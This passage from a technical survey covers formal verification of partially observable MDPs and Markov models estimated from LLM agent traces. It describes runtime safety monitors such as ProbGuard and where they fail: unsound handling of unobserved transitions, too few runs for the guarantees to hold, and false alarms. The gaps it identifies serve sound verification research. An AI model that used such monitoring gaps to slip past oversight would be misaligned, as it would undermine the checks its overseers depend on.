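One can treat each set of possible states as a single state of a new, finite MDP. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, show with an example that the result can be wrong. Suppose a robot at the Dock slides into the Storeroom with probability one half at every step, and it cannot observe whether this has happened. From the first step on, the set is always "Dock or Storeroom". If the designer gives each set the largest priority of its members, the robot appears to be at a goal forever, although it almost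 surely ends up in the Storeroom.

For a Büchi objective, a designer can avoid this error by tracking the true state together with the set. The pair "in the Storeroom, but possibly at the Dock" has no path to the goal, so the policy fails the test. There are still finitely many pairs, and an algorithm can decide almost-sure winning in exponential time. For parity objectives, no algorithm can decide almost-sure winning for every POMDP.

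A robot with a broken charge indicator shows what goes wrong. Each time it waits at the Dock, an incomplete charge becomes complete with probability one half. A power cut sometimes empties the battery during a wait, and the robot always detects this. If the robot leaves with a full charge, it makes a delivery, which has priority 2. If it leaves before then, it breaks down, which has priority 3, and staff bring it back. Everything else has priority 1. To win, the robot must make infinitely many deliveries and break down only finitely often.

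The robot can win by waiting longer each time. Before its $n$-th departure, it stays until $n$ waits in a row have passed without a power cut, so it leaves uncharged with probability $2^{-n}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so it almost surely breaks down only finitely often. A robot with finite memory can't keep lengthening its waits, so if it keeps leaving, it almost surely keeps breaking down. Belly and colleagues prove undecidability by replacing the charging with an arbitrary hidden process. The robot then wins only if some sequences of actions bring the probability of a full charge arbitrarily close to one, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such sequences exist.

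### Revelations

A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent almost surely knows its exact state infinitely often. The charging robot's POMDP is weakly revealing because the robot knows its battery is empty after every power cut. According to Belly and colleagues, any winning policy for the MDP of sets, where each set takes the largest priority among its states, also wins in a weakly revealing POMDP. If the priorities are only 0, 1 and 2, the converse also holds, so the method gives the right answer for safety with a Büchi objective. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, the problem remains undecidable. In the charging example, the robot can't tell whether it is on a delivery or about to break down. The set of these possible states has priority 3, so the method misses the winning policy.

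A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of coming with a signal that identifies the new state. Suppose the charge indicator works correctly one time in a hundred. The robot can wait until the indicator shows a full charge and never break down, without lengthening its waits. In strongly revealing POMDPs, the method is correct for all parity objectives, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. A designer can check in polynomial time whether a model is strongly revealing, but checking whether it is weakly revealing is EXPTIME-complete.

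Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revealing POMDPs* that strong revelation also ensures that an agent that can win with probability arbitrarily close to one can win almost surely. The agent's best probability of winning equals its best probability of knowingly reaching a state from which it can win almost surely. An algorithm can approximate this value in exponential time. In general POMDPs, no algorithm can decide whether an agent can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to one.

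The condition is useful even for a POMDP that doesn't meet it. A designer can add a small chance of revealing the state to every transition and solve the new model. If the agent can't win almost surely in the new model, it can't do so in the original either, because it has less information there. If it can, the original question remains open.

Belly and colleagues also tested their method on a strongly revealing version of a standard problem in which an agent must listen to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. Three deep reinforcement learning programs did worse than their method over 500 simulated runs. The programs used default settings and trained for only 10,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

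### Hidden states and uncertain probabilities together

The sensors may be poor and the probabilities uncertain at the same time. A robust POMDP is a robust MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Since the adversary may change the probabilities at every step, the model covers drift within known limits. Latha and colleagues use their equivalence with stochastic games to obtain these results for almost-sure winning:

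| Objective | Environment sees the state | Environment sees only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

An adversary that sees everything leaves the Büchi problem in the same complexity class as in an ordinary POMDP. If the adversary's view is also limited, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists. If the agent has to win on every possible run, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for all parity objectives in both cases, because the probabilities of the runs no longer matter.

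### Models built from an agent's traces

Even in a finite, fixed and fully observed world, one transition missing from the model can void the guarantee. This is a serious problem for AI agents that run on language models, because nobody has written down their states and transitions. A complete state would have to include the conversation so far and every file or web page the agent can reach. Several groups now estimate Markov models from traces (records of what an agent did). Most want to predict failures in tasks that end, and none proves that an agent almost surely stays safe and keeps returning to a goal.

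*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. It counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs to obtain a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability that the chain will stay safe from the current state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

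The test ran on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.9.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The chains are small, and the team measured the monitor's delay for models of up to 32 states. In a second test, the team ran the monitor on a driving program that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, but how far ahead it warned ranged from 15.84 down to 0.01 seconds. With a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

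The method has a PAC guarantee on the estimated probability of staying safe, but 30 runs are too few for the guarantee to apply. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state. If the facts don't include how much water is left in the pot, the state "stove on, agent away" covers both a harmless situation and the start of a fire, and more runs won't correct this.

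These models also need a rule for transitions that never occurred in the data. For the household agent, Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible. If a state occurred 184 times and has four possible successors, the rule alone gives a successor that never followed it a probability of 1/188. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats unobserved transitions as absent.

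Neither rule works for an endless task. Adding one to the counts makes an accident almost sure in the model if it stays possible from every state, however safe the agent really is. Leaving out unobserved transitions makes an accident impossible in the model if it hasn't happened yet, but after 30 runs without an accident, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident probabilities above roughly 10% per run.

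Koohestani and colleagues build an MDP whose actions are the agent's tools, and use a decision tree to group similar moments into states. A model checker then computes the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. Both figures assume the best choice of tools, which may not be the agent's choice. For the robot in the Corridor, the lowest possible probability of falling is zero even if the robot always drives fast and jumps. They have tested the system only on a simple program that reads and writes files, with 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 containing anomalies. It detected unusual trace lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the ratios. It can't yet refine the states automatically.

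*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) checks more carefully whether a Markov chain fits the traces at all. Its program, TraceToChain, tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known, and whether the chain predicts how long runs take to succeed. On seven sets of controlled traces, the program fitted a chain to half the runs and predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps for the other half, with a largest error of 0.053. It has not yet been tested on raw traces from standard agent benchmarks. In every state, the program adds one to the count of exits to success and one to the count of exits to failure, so every run in the model eventually ends in one or the other. An agent that loops forever would therefore appear to finish eventually.

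Some monitors don't need a Markov chain. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovers finite state machines from traces and uses them to flag runs of a software-engineering agent that are likely to fail. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a security rule when the detectors that enforce it sometimes fail. The bound holds however the failures are correlated. For example, suppose private data leak only when two detectors both miss them, and each detector misses 1% of cases. The risk is 0.01% if the failures are independent, but 1% if both detectors miss the same cases.

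An exact result is possible if the environment is a known MDP and the language model only chooses the actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each reachable state in a prompt, record the action the model chooses and add the states that action can lead to. Fixed random seeds make the model always answer the same prompt in the same way, so it acts as a memoryless policy and the result is a finite Markov chain. They tested small open models on simple tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 squares, and the models generally did worse than policies from deep reinforcement learning. One could also check whether the goal can be reached from every state in such a chain, to determine whether the agent almost surely keeps returning to it. The answer would hold only for that language model with that prompt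 and seed, in an environment that matches the MDP.
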